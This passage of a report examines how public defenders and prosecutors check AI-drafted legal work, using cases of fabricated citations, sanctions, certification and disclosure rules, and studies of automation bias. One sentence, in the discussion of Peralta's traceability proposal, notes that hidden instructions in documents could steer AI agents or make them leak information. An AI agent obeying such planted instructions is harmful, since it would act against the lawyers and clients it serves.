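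The lawyer has to talk to the client to learn what the client wants. This driver may want a plea deal built around treatment. A strong motion can improve the prosecutor's offer, but the prosecutor may also withdraw the offer once the defence files the motion. *A Inteligência Artificial na Defensoria Pública* (Chaveiro, 2025), a study of Brazil's public defenders, proposes a model of AI governance that includes ethical supervision and "escuta qualificada", or skilled listening to the client. The model is not binding, but listening to the client is a part of validation that a lawyer cannot do by comparing texts.

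After the check, the defender accepts, amends or discards the draft. Here the defender will probably amend it, because it misdescribes a holding, overstates a fact and has no answer on consent. Discarding makes sense when the main theory is wrong or when repairs would take longer than starting from a colleague's old motion. The defender can still keep any useful cases from a discarded draft. The lawyer signs whatever goes to the court. *Lawyer Files ChatGPT's False Claims in Murder Appeal* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the consequences for a New Mexico lawyer who filed material ChatGPT had invented included disciplinary proceedings.

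If checking the citations takes two hours, as Cheong and colleagues suggest, and reviewing the recordings and the rest of the file takes another four, the check uses six of the national panel's 35 hours for a low-grade felony. But the defender would have owed the client much of that reading anyway, so using AI doesn't add all six hours.

### Decisions that belong to the client

Some decisions belong to the client, so a lawyer's approval is not enough. Under Rule 1.2 of the Model Rules, a client in a criminal case decides, after advice from the lawyer, whether to plead guilty, give up a jury trial or testify. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court also treated whether to appeal as a fundamental decision for the client, but left the lawyer to choose which arguments to make on appeal.

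The Court added to these choices in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). A defence lawyer had told the jury that his client killed three people, hoping the admission would prevent a death sentence, although the client insisted he was innocent. The Court ordered a new trial because the decision to maintain innocence belonged to the client. A model asked to draft the most effective opening statement might well include a similar concession. Even if the lawyer checked every fact in the draft and found the strategy sensible, the lawyer would have no right to use it over the client's objection.

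The lawyer usually decides whether to file a motion to exclude evidence, after talking with the client. But AI output can also affect the client's own decisions if the lawyer's advice relies on it. If a summary gives the maximum sentence as ten years when it is five, a client who accepts a plea offer because of that error has formally made the decision but had no fair chance to make it well. The defender should check the sentence range, the terms of the offer and its effects on immigration status or housing before advising the client, because the client cannot check them.

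Under Opinion 512, a lawyer may also need to consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision, such as an evaluation of how the case is likely to end. For a defender, that would include a model's estimate of the chance of conviction. Colombia's guide sets a more general limit, allowing AI to support the defence but never to decide on a person's rights.

### The pre-filled letters of the Crown Prosecution Service

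The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, builds the check into how its staff write letters. *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, its public transparency record from August 2025, describes the process. The tool drafts letters and emails to people outside the CPS and plays no part in decisions about prosecutions.

Fixed rules match the letter to a standard template, and a GPT-4 model chooses the template when the rules cannot. The software fills in the required information from the CPS case management system, and the model rewrites legal language in plainer words. The draft opens in a text editor, where a member of staff adds the context of the case and corrects the wording. Other staff review and approve the letter before it goes out. Once the letter is final, the software deletes the data from the tool.

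At the time of the record, 30 people were using a trial version. They had made 230 requests, for which the model took in about 424,000 tokens and produced about 20,000. The average request used about 1,845 tokens of input and produced 86 tokens, or roughly 65 words. A letter may take several requests, but judging by these figures, the model seems to write only a small part of it. A reviewer then has far less machine-written prose to check than in a ten-page motion.

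The template also helps prevent omissions, because every letter has the same required fields. Staff used to copy details by hand into Word documents, which could introduce mistakes, and automatic filling removes that step. But if the case system holds the wrong hearing date, the letter will too, and a reviewer who compares the two will not catch the error.

The CPS relies on "human accuracy and quality checks" to deal with hallucination, supported by training, audits and a usage policy. According to the record, the CPS compared the model's letters with manual ones, but the record includes neither the results nor the number of drafts staff had to correct. The procedure is sensible, but the record does not show how well it works.

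Defenders could use the same design for letters about court dates, requests for records and simple applications for more time. It suits a motion to exclude evidence less well, because the argument changes with the facts. A template could still fill in the court, the charge and the standard legal test, and leave blanks for the timestamp of the search and the reason it was unlawful. The defender would have to open the recording to fill in those blanks.

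### The Council on Criminal Justice framework

The CPS record concerns one tool. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) gives agencies a general procedure for deciding whether to adopt an AI tool and, if so, what oversight it needs. The Council is a nonpartisan American organisation. Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, chairs the task force that produced the framework, and Microsoft is one of the task force's funders.

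The procedure has five phases. The agency defines its problem and tests its own readiness, classifies the tool, negotiates a contract, introduces the tool with a pilot, and then monitors it. Classification begins with a screen for unacceptable uses, such as decisions on detention without the possibility of substantial human review. If the tool passes, the agency rates its risk and opportunity as either low or substantial.

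| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Careful implementation with enhanced safeguards | Generally avoid |
| Low risk | Standard deployment | Evaluate costs and benefits first |

A tool that drafts defence motions would almost certainly count as substantial risk. It processes sensitive personal data, affects the right to counsel and can influence a plea, and any one of these points to that rating. The task force deliberately set the threshold low. It suggests that substantial risk might begin at four on a scale of one to ten.

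The opportunity rating is harder to predict. A substantial rating calls for evidence from pilots or independent research, and the framework advises scepticism towards improvements that lack it. An office that wants to be the first to use a new drafting tool has no such evidence, so the tool falls in the "generally avoid" box. The office's own pilot would come two phases later. The office could use results from elsewhere or run a small test before the formal process, but the sequence favours tools that others have already tried.

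Under the framework, human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has access to the relevant information, enough time, training and the authority to override the tool, and if there is documentation and accountability. A signature alone is not enough, and an office that gives a lawyer only ten minutes to check a motion has not met the standard, however good the lawyer is.

Other requirements fit drafting poorly. Agencies should document every override and the reason for it. This works when software recommends detention and a judge disagrees, but a defender who rewrites half a motion may override the model many times on a single page. Substantial-risk tools also require independent validation, a community advisory committee and a full reassessment every year, which a lawyer who takes appointed cases alone cannot provide. Users may adapt the framework to their capacity, and the task force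 leaves open whether states or professional associations should share the burden through joint reviews and lists of pre-approved suppliers.

The March framework groups public defenders with community representatives who raise concerns about AI, rather than with the agencies that use it. In September, the task force turned to defenders' own use of AI. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) includes a hypothetical case about defenders who use general-purpose AI for research, document review, discovery analysis, motion drafting and case preparation. The case can illustrate how an office might reason, but it is not evidence that the resulting checks catch errors. The task force does not endorse or reject any product. It stresses that the same technology raises different questions depending on the user, the purpose, the data and the capacity for oversight, so an office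 has good reason to assess a transcription tool and a motion drafter separately, even when one company sells both.

### Checking everything or scaling the check

The texts differ on how much review AI output needs. Colombia's guide calls for verification whenever AI is used, and the Council's appendix calls for substantive review of all AI-generated content in official work. Opinion 512 lets the amount of review vary with the tool and the task. The dispute is mostly about summaries, transcripts and research notes that stay inside the office, since nobody in it defends filing an unread motion.

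One reason to check every output is that a lawyer cannot tell which ones are wrong by looking at them, as with NotebookLM's answers in New Jersey. If low-risk tasks were exempt, busy lawyers would also have reason to class too many tasks as low-risk. Even a reminder letter can lead to an arrest warrant if it gives the wrong court date and the client misses the hearing. A rule with no exceptions is also easier for a manager to teach and enforce.

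Supporters of a scaled check argue that if lawyers must give every output the same scrutiny, they will spend time confirming routine summaries that they could have spent on motions and client visits. A complete check of recordings is often impossible because nobody has time to watch all the footage. A transcript with some errors may be much better for the client than a recording nobody has opened.

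Opinion 512 gives an example of how the amount of checking could scale. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts can first test the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. If the summaries prove accurate, the lawyer does not have to read every remaining contract. The opinion also accepts that a specialised legal tool, or one the lawyer has had good experience with, may need less checking.

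If a defender checks 60 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, the defender can be reasonably confident that the tool's true error rate is below about 4.9%. If that rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding no errors in 60 summaries is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. In a case with 100,000 records, a rate just under 4.9% would still mean almost 4,900 faulty summaries. This may be acceptable for deciding what to read first, but it does not justify telling a client that the file contains nothing helpful.

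Sampling is even weaker when the lawyer needs to find a single moment. Suppose a tool flags 5 hours out of 200 hours of video, but the client's request for a lawyer lasts a few seconds in the other 195. A defender who watches 10 of those 195 hours at random has about a 5% chance of seeing it. Asking the client when the request happened and watching that hour would be a far better use of the time. Scaling the check therefore has to mean choosing a method that suits the likely error, not just reviewing less.

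An internal summary can need more careful checking than a court filing, especially when it supports a decision to do nothing or to recommend a plea. A prosecutor or judge may catch a false citation in a filed motion, but nobody outside the office reads the summary that led a defender not to file one. Offices that vary the check by task may be tempted to rank tasks by how formal the product is, but that ranking ignores who else will see a mistake.

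The better rule is probably for a lawyer to check everything that leaves the office or that a client's decision rests on, with lighter checks for output that only helps a lawyer decide what to read next. A defender could then let software sort 100,000 records after a modest test, but would go back to the recording before advising the client that the search was lawful. These uses are hard to keep apart because a summary made for sorting can later become the basis of plea advice. A defender who reuses the summary that way must verify it then, even if a lighter check was enough when the model wrote it.

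## How courts and opponents can tell whether the check was made

A judge or opposing lawyer reading a motion can see which cases it cites, but not whether the lawyer who filed it opened any of them. The opposing lawyer usually learns that the check failed only by finding an error. Courts and offices can get better evidence in six ways: the lawyer's signature, a certificate that someone verified the citations, disclosure of AI use, retained drafts and logs, audits by supervisors, and sanctions. The failings of one California prosecutor's office show how most of these work.

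### Six briefs in Nevada County

In April 2025 a judge in Nevada County, California, ordered Kyle Kjoller to stay in jail without bail. The New York Times story *Prosecutor Used Flawed A.I. to Keep a Man in Jail* (2025) describes Kjoller as a 57-year-old welder charged with illegal gun possession. In August, Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit working with the county's public defender, asked the state Court of Appeal to review the detention. Deputy District Attorney Madison Maxwell filed the prosecution's answer on 4 September. *California Courts Send Clear Message*, by Toral, Bac and Soholt, reports that the answer cited eight cases, of which three did not exist and three more contained nothing resembling what the prosecution claimed.

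Kjoller's lawyers then looked for other examples. *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026) lists six flawed briefs in four cases. It is one side's argument, but the office has conceded that all four cases were affected.

| Defendant | Brief filed | What prosecutors opposed | Who raised the errors | All errors corrected, or withdrawal requested |
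|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | 8 August 2025 | Excluding evidence | Judge, 28 August | 28 August 2025 |
| McGrath | 13 August 2025 | Mental health diversion | Defence, 30 October | 5 January 2026 |
| Kjoller | 4 September 2025 | Release from jail | Defence, 17 September | 27 February 2026 |
| Mosley | 11 September 2025 | Mental health diversion | Defence, 12 November | 15 January 2026 |

Mental health diversion lets a defendant receive treatment in place of prosecution. The remaining two briefs were amended versions of the McGrath and Mosley filings, dated 13 November. They removed some fabrications but still cited real cases for points those cases did not address. Four days later the office told the trial court that it had corrected the errors.

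Maxwell denied using AI. Her explanations included mixing up cases open in different browser tabs and putting quotation marks around words she meant to italicise. The office's second-in-command, Lydia Stuart, told the public defender that the invented cases were real, and warned that a request for sanctions could itself break ethical rules. Stuart later told the court that she had only been stating a general principle.

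The Court of Appeal twice refused to impose sanctions but ordered a new bail hearing, according to the ABA Journal. Kjoller was convicted at trial on firearms charges. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court sent the sanctions question back to the lower court and required it to make the prosecutors explain themselves, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. The prosecutors' office then admitted that its answer had "all the markings" of AI errors.

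In August 2026 Maxwell gave a different account under oath, which Johnson (2026) reported for the news organisation CalMatters in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*. Maxwell said she was in her first job after law school and had used generative AI to edit filings without knowing that it could insert invented cases. She said Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without giving them a policy or training, and had refused to let her report the mistakes to the court at once. Days later the appeal court appointed a judge to investigate. A year after the first brief, the court still had not decided whether to sanction anyone.

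The false answer defended a detention that, according to Santina and colleagues, the appeal court later found unlawful. It also took up the time of a public defender's office with less than half the prosecutors' resources. It did not stop Kjoller from getting a new bail hearing, and because it concerned bail, it did not directly affect the conviction.

### Signatures and certificates

A signature identifies the lawyer who answers for a filing. It takes no extra work and gives a judge someone to question. But lawyers sign every filing, whether or not they have read it, so a signature is poor evidence that anyone checked it. District Attorney Jesse Wilson's name was on all six Nevada County briefs. A second lawyer's signature can be equally poor evidence. In a Wisconsin case described in Mealey's' *Court Imposes $4,000 Sanction For ‘Pervasive’ Errors In Legal Filings* (2025), a federal magistrate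 judge fined one lawyer $4,000 for AI-generated errors and another $500 for signing off on amended versions that still contained errors.

In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person would check anything it drafted against print reporters or a traditional legal database. A certificate like this reminds the lawyer to check and makes it harder to plead ignorance afterwards. Signing it takes a moment. The checking takes longer, but the lawyer has a duty to do it anyway.

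Certificates become a formality when the same sentence goes at the end of every brief. Maxwell had already signed a stronger statement than most certificates, verifying under penalty of perjury that she had read the Kjoller answer and that its contents were true. A more useful certificate would list each authority, the page that supports the point and the date the lawyer last checked that the authority was still good law. A lawyer who had not opened a case would have to make up the page number, and an opponent could check any entry in a few minutes.

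Even this would cover only the law. A certificate for a criminal appeal should also cover references to the trial record, which is where the New Mexico brief had its errors. A certificate can do little about omissions, because the lawyer cannot list what the draft left out.

### Disclosure of AI use

Courts in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, require lawyers to disclose AI use. In February 2026 Judge David Hughes sanctioned the county's district attorney, Xavier Solis, for not disclosing that he had used AI in a response to a defence request to dismiss a burglary case. The judge also criticised the response for "hallucinated and false citations", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenosha County (Wisconsin) DA Sanctioned for AI Hallucinations* (2026), which quotes Wisconsin Public Radio.

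Hughes struck out the filing and dismissed the cases against two men, Christain and Cornelius Garrett, whom prosecutors had charged in 2023 with a combined 74 offences, 38 of them felonies. CBS 58's *Judge sanctions Kenosha district attorney for AI in court, case dismissed* reports that lawyers gave reasons other than the false citations for the dismissal, and FOX6's *Kenosha County DA sanctioned; AI use called into question* reports that the judge found the cases should not have gone forward to trial years earlier. The dismissals were without prejudice, as Hoodline's *Kenosha Judge Smacks DA After Bogus AI Citations Blow Break-In Cases* (2026) notes, so prosecutors can file the charges again.

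Disclosure helps a judge see which filings may deserve a closer look. A judge can also enforce a disclosure requirement without first working out how a false citation came about. Cheong and colleagues report that American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, some requiring disclosure and some banning AI-generated filings. A private lawyer who takes appointed cases told them that the disclosure orders were "vague and unenforceable", because nobody can agree whether generative AI includes automatic spelling correction.

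How a disclosure order defines AI use matters more now that the main legal databases have AI built in. If an order covers every use, nearly every brief will carry the same notice and judges will learn nothing from it. If it covers only "substantial" use, the lawyers who most need watching will decide for themselves whether their use counts. Maxwell used AI to edit, which many lawyers would not regard as having AI write the brief.

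Defenders also object that disclosure may reveal their work product. If an order requires the lawyer to describe what the tool did, and the defender writes that it compared two officers' accounts of whether the client agreed to a search, the prosecutor learns which point worries the defence. Naming the product reveals much less, and the court in *Morgan* did not protect the name of the tool. Prompts, however, can set out the defence theory almost word for word.

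Supporters of certificates reply that a court can demand accuracy without asking how a filing was drafted. A lawyer can write, "I have read every authority cited here, and each supports the point for which I cite it." The statement means the same whether the draft came from a model, a paralegal or a colleague's old brief. It also works when nobody knows where an error came from. Maxwell says she still cannot tell which of her errors came from AI, and the Nebraska Supreme Court never settled the origin of the fictitious cases before it. Checking whether a case exists takes minutes, while the argument over what produced the Nevada County citations has lasted more than a year.

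The certificate is the better rule for defence motions. The case for disclosure is stronger when the AI-written document is itself evidence, because the reader then needs to know whose words it contains.

### Drafts and logs

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose on a report that it was written wholly or partly with AI. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep a record of who used the software and which recordings the draft was based on.

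With the first draft, a defender can compare what the camera recorded, what the software wrote and what the officer signed. Suppose the draft says that the driver "appeared nervous" and the officer left that in, but nothing on the video supports it. The defender can ask in cross-examination whether the officer remembers the nervousness or only approved the sentence. With only the final report, the defender would not know to ask. The law requires agencies to keep the draft, but a defender may still have to request it in discovery.

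A lawyer's draft differs from a police report because it contains argument rather than a witness's account. Giving it to the other side would expose ideas the lawyer considered and dropped. An office can still keep drafts for its own supervisors, and for a judge to read privately if a dispute arises. Kjoller's lawyers asked the appeal court to order production of all earlier drafts of the flawed briefs. Those drafts could show whether the invented cases were pasted in as one block and whether anyone changed them afterwards.

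Drafts and logs are limited evidence that a lawyer checked the model's work. If the final motion is identical to the model's draft, the lawyer may have skipped the check, or may have done it and found nothing wrong. A database log can show that the lawyer opened a case for four minutes, but not that the lawyer read the right page. Logs are most useful for showing that a check cannot have happened, for example when a lawyer claims to have read twelve cases and the database has no record of anyone opening them.

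Storage is cheap, but every retained copy is another place from which client information can leak. The Crown Prosecution Service deletes the data from its letter-drafting tool once a letter is final, which protects the people named in it but also removes the tool's own record of what the reviewer changed. Retained files may also go unread, and retention depends on the honesty of whoever holds them. A federal judge in Alabama found in 2026 that a lawyer had destroyed evidence of AI misuse to evade the court's questions, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’ By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026). The judge removed the lawyer from the case and barred them from practising in the district.

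An Argentine proposal would make such records part of the check itself. Peralta (2026), in *Trazabilidad, validación humana y uso defendible de inteligencia artificial y agentes*, argues that a correct result is not enough if nobody can reconstruct how it was produced. The lawyer should be able to explain what the tool was used for, what material it received, which sources it consulted and what substantive review followed, but need not fully understand how the model works. The standard is higher for AI agents that can search files and take actions by themselves, because hidden instructions in a document might steer them or make them leak information.

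Peralta's article is a proposal with no legal force in Argentina or elsewhere. Its argument rests on professional duties, and it does not test whether lawyers who keep such records make fewer mistakes. Peralta is also an independent consultant on AI in law, who stands to gain if firms decide they need help with traceability. Still, the basic idea is easy to adopt. A defender could add a short note to the file recording which tool drafted the motion, which documents it received and what the lawyer corrected. The note would stay in the office unless a court had reason to ask for it. The risk is that lawyers will fill it in from memory or copy an earlier note.

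### Audits by supervisors

An audit can reveal a pattern that no single judge can see. The judge in Turner's case found false quotations in one brief but had no reason to look at McGrath's, which the same office had filed five days later. A supervisor auditing the office's filings could have looked at both briefs that afternoon.

According to Stuart, supervisors told staff after the judge's warning to check all their past filings. The office said in a statement carried by YubaNet that it had reminded its lawyers to verify every citation independently. But it filed four more flawed briefs after the warning. It named an AI policy coordinator on 7 November, issued an AI policy on 10 November, and filed the two "corrected" briefs that still contained errors on 13 November.

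The office later audited 18 months of its briefs and reported only "minor or non-substantive citation issues", which it did not attribute to AI, according to The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. Santina and colleagues object that the office did not disclose how many briefs it had read, who read them or how the readers decided which errors were minor. The finding may be correct, but outsiders cannot test it, and the office had previously described the McGrath errors as mere "citation inaccuracies".

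A thorough audit takes many hours. After lawyers at the firm Butler Snow filed invented citations in an Alabama civil case, it hired another firm to review their past work. Twenty-eight lawyers went through more than 2,400 citations, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. At ten minutes each, that would take 400 hours, the time the national panel of defence lawyers allowed for about eleven low-grade felony cases. An overloaded defender office could not do this routinely, but it could have a second lawyer open every authority in one randomly chosen filing per colleague every few months, provided nobody knows in advance which filing will be chosen.

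Supervisors also need to know what to look for. Santina and colleagues cite a January 2026 decision in which a New York court held that a supervising lawyer had breached professional rules over a subordinate's fabricated citations. The supervisor did not understand the technology well enough to oversee its use, and had not made sure the subordinate's explanation was candid. Written policies are no substitute for informed supervision. Butler Snow had controls in place and had repeatedly warned its lawyers about AI before some of them were disqualified over fake citations, as Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports.

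### Sanctions

Sanctions come after the harm, but the process leading up to them can reveal a lot. A judge usually starts with an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. In Nevada County, the office made its admission only after the state Supreme Court had required such an order.

*United States v. Hayes* is the clearest example involving a public defender. In November 2024 Andrew Francisco, an assistant federal defender in California, cited a fictitious case and quotation in a motion to unseal documents. When prosecutors pointed this out in their reply, Francisco called it an inadvertent citation error, denied using AI and did not acknowledge that the case was fictitious. Libertarian Guide's *Federal Public Defender Submits Brief with Nonexistent Citation* quotes the magistrate judge's finding that Francisco had knowingly made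 misleading statements in writing and at a hearing. The judge fined Francisco $1,500, referred the matter to the state bar and had the order sent to every judge in the district. The false citation concerned access to documents, not Hayes's guilt, but Hayes's lawyer had lost credibility with the court in the middle of the case.

Courts treat private lawyers who take appointed cases more harshly in one respect, because courts can take that work away. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit removed the appointed lawyer and refused to pay for the appeal. Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings* reports that a federal judge in Alabama fined another lawyer $5,000, ordered the lawyer to notify current and future clients, and asked a court panel to consider removing the lawyer from the list for appointed criminal cases. These measures protect later clients, but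 they leave fewer lawyers to take appointments, and the current client has to start again with a new lawyer.

Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that a public defender took over the New Mexico appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving life for murder, a week before the court fined his former private lawyer. The fine does not reduce the public defender's caseload.

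Georgia's Supreme Court may have imposed the heaviest penalty so far on a prosecutor over AI use when it barred Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, from appearing before it for six months. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* says she had repeatedly filed wrong or fictitious citations in a murder case.

Small fines are unlikely to deter anyone. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Butler Snow case, the judge called reprimands and modest fines "insufficient deterrents" and disqualified three lawyers. She added that such penalties have little effect when the client knows of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer. Public defenders' clients usually can't choose whether to keep their lawyer, so they depend on the court or the defender's office to act.

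Sanction amounts are also hard to reconcile. A California appeal court fined a private lawyer $10,000 in a civil case and called the sum conservative because the lawyer had expressed remorse. Francisco paid $1,500 after a judge found that he had misled the court. If sanctions are meant to reward candour, the amounts should reflect that more clearly. Ordering the offending side to pay for the time its opponent spent finding the errors would at least have a clear basis. Kjoller's public defender asked for $23,000 for that time.

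### What the public count leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in France, keeps the best-known public database of court decisions on fabricated citations. Cheong and colleagues report that it listed 1,345 incidents by April 2026 and that about 60% involved people representing themselves. California alone had more than 130 by August 2026, according to CalMatters.

The database is good evidence that the problem is common and has not gone away. It cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many of those a lawyer checked. A rising count could mean that lawyers are getting careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have started looking for mistakes. The entries also don't show whether a mistake changed the outcome for anyone.

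The database also misses errors that no court has ruled on. In November 2025, when the Nevada County briefs were already national news, it listed only one case involving prosecutors, from Israel, according to the ABA Journal. By then the Court of Appeal had refused to impose sanctions. The database probably undercounts mischaracterised authority even more than invented cases, and it hardly includes omissions at all.

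The California Public Defenders Association argues that prosecutors' errors are especially unlikely to be discovered. A defender with hundreds of open cases has little time to look up an opponent's citations, and many of those cases end in a plea before anyone does.

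## Why reviewers miss errors

A lawyer who checks an AI draft in good faith can still miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two such errors in aviation and other monitoring work: acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to point out. A defender makes the first error by leaving a misquoted case in a motion, and the second by not watching an hour of video that a summary skipped.

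The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. They were labelling data, not practising law, but lawyers face a similar temptation to leave a bad citation in place, because replacing it may take an hour.

### Experiments with law students and doctors

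The most detailed legal experiment concerns default judgments in civil debt cases, which are rulings against people who never answered the claim. The court in Los Angeles has to check over a dozen requirements before it grants one to a company that buys debts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The students were randomly assigned to work either without AI or with an AI recommendation on each requirement, supported by quotations from the file.

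The students with AI were more accurate overall and caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students judged correctly. Multiplying the published detection rates by the number of defects gives the number each group caught.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
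| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request matches the original claim | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The unaided students missed 22 of the 89 defects, and the students with AI missed 14, or about one in six, despite having a checklist and more time than court staff usually get. Some of the missed defects may be items the students ran out of time to check, because the website recorded any unfinished item as satisfied. An office that builds a review form should record unfinished items as unchecked.

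No comparable legal experiment has tested how citations affect a reviewer's trust, so the closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. They also judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. Doctors who had first answered correctly resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when no source seemed to support it, but only 35% when at least one did. Apparent support also made doctors more likely to accept correct advice, raising the rate from 34% to 77%.

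These doctors had assessed the sources, so failure to check them cannot fully explain the result. Some evidently found support for a wrong answer. A lawyer can make the same mistake by opening *People v. Lopez*, finding the passage that describes the old rule on car searches, and stopping before the court rejects it. A linked citation makes the passage quicker to find, but the lawyer still has to read further to learn that the court rejected the rule.

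Evidence about lawyers' habits is thinner. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The experience may have taught them to check, but students who check more will also find more fabrications. In Australia, LSJ reports that several students in a study of 28 law students' assignments had not followed their training on responsible AI use.

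Automation bias may be weaker among professionals doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence or none. Military training also seems to help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on an identification task 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Public defenders have the expertise and care about the result, but they often lack the time to review drafts carefully.

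### How errors survive a check

Suppose a draft makes n checkable claims, each wrong with probability p, and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors. The chance that a given claim is wrong and stays wrong is p(1 − d). The chance that at least one error survives is therefore

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If an AI draft makes 20 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, then each claim has a 1% chance (0.05 × 0.2) of being an error the reviewer misses. The chance that the reviewer misses at least one error in the draft is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, it rises to about 40%.

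| Share of errors caught | 5% of claims wrong | 2% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 33% |
| 50% | 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 18% | 8% |
| 95% | 5% | 2% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for defence motions, but the table shows how a better tool can fail to produce better filings. If the error rate falls from 5% to 2% but the reviewer relaxes and catches 50% of errors instead of 80%, the chance that at least one error survives review stays at 18%.

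Reviewers may well relax in this way, though the best evidence again comes from outside law. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a brief is a different task, but a lawyer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 drafts has a similar reason to expect no errors in the next.

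The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each one. In practice, one misread case can cause errors in five sentences of the same motion. For the same average error rate, this clustering means that fewer drafts contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. Errors also differ in how easy they are to spot. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average might catch nearly every invented case but very few subtle misstatements.

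### What a summary leaves out

The formula counts only the claims that a draft makes, so it does not cover omissions.

Suppose four officers' cameras recorded eight hours of video at the petrol station in the Bellevue case. Ninety minutes into the third recording, the cashier tells an officer that another man was driving the car that morning, which supports the client's account that a friend had borrowed it. The AI summary describes the stop, the search and the arrest accurately but doesn't mention the cashier. The defender could check every line of the summary against the video and still miss the remark, because no line refers to it.

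Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors violate a defendant's constitutional rights if they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, even in good faith. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) makes them responsible for learning of favourable evidence that the police hold. A prosecutor who watches and hands over only the passages that software flagged could therefore violate those rights without knowing that the rest of the recording contained favourable evidence, such as the cashier's words.

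Handing over all eight hours will usually satisfy the duty. In *United States v. Skilling* (2009), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors generally need not point the defence to helpful evidence within a larger body of disclosed material. The defender then has to find the cashier's remark, possibly with software much like the prosecutor's. If both tools skip conversations that seem unrelated to the search, neither side will hear the remark, and no court will have a reason to ask about it.

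The defender's best protection is to start from the client's account. If the client says a friend had the car, the defender can search the transcripts for any mention of another driver and listen to each conversation with a bystander. Software that highlights passages in the original may also be safer than software that replaces the original with a summary. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, compared the two with 206 law students reading legal complaints. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting can draw attention away from unmarked text, but the defender can still read that text on the page.

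### Dialects and second languages

Transcription software makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. Its word error rate is the number of words it substitutes, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial systems on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Current products make fewer errors, but an office should test them on its own clients' calls before assuming that the gap has closed.

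Transcription software can also insert speech that never happened. In a later study, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of its transcriptions, and did so more often when speakers paused for longer. Police interviews contain many long pauses, and an invented admission could do great harm.

A human check does not reliably fix such errors. For *Testifying While Black* (2019), Taylor Jones and colleagues asked 27 Philadelphia court reporters to transcribe recorded sentences in African American English, and the reporters made errors in about 40% of the sentences. A reviewer who doesn't know the dialect may play the recording and hear what the transcript led them to expect.

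A small difference in how a statement is understood can decide whether a confession is admissible. Warren Demesme told detectives in Louisiana, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". In 2017 the state's Supreme Court declined to review the case, and one justice wrote that the reference to a "lawyer dog" was too ambiguous to require the police to stop questioning him. Someone who knows the dialect would hear a request for a lawyer, with "dawg" as a form of address.

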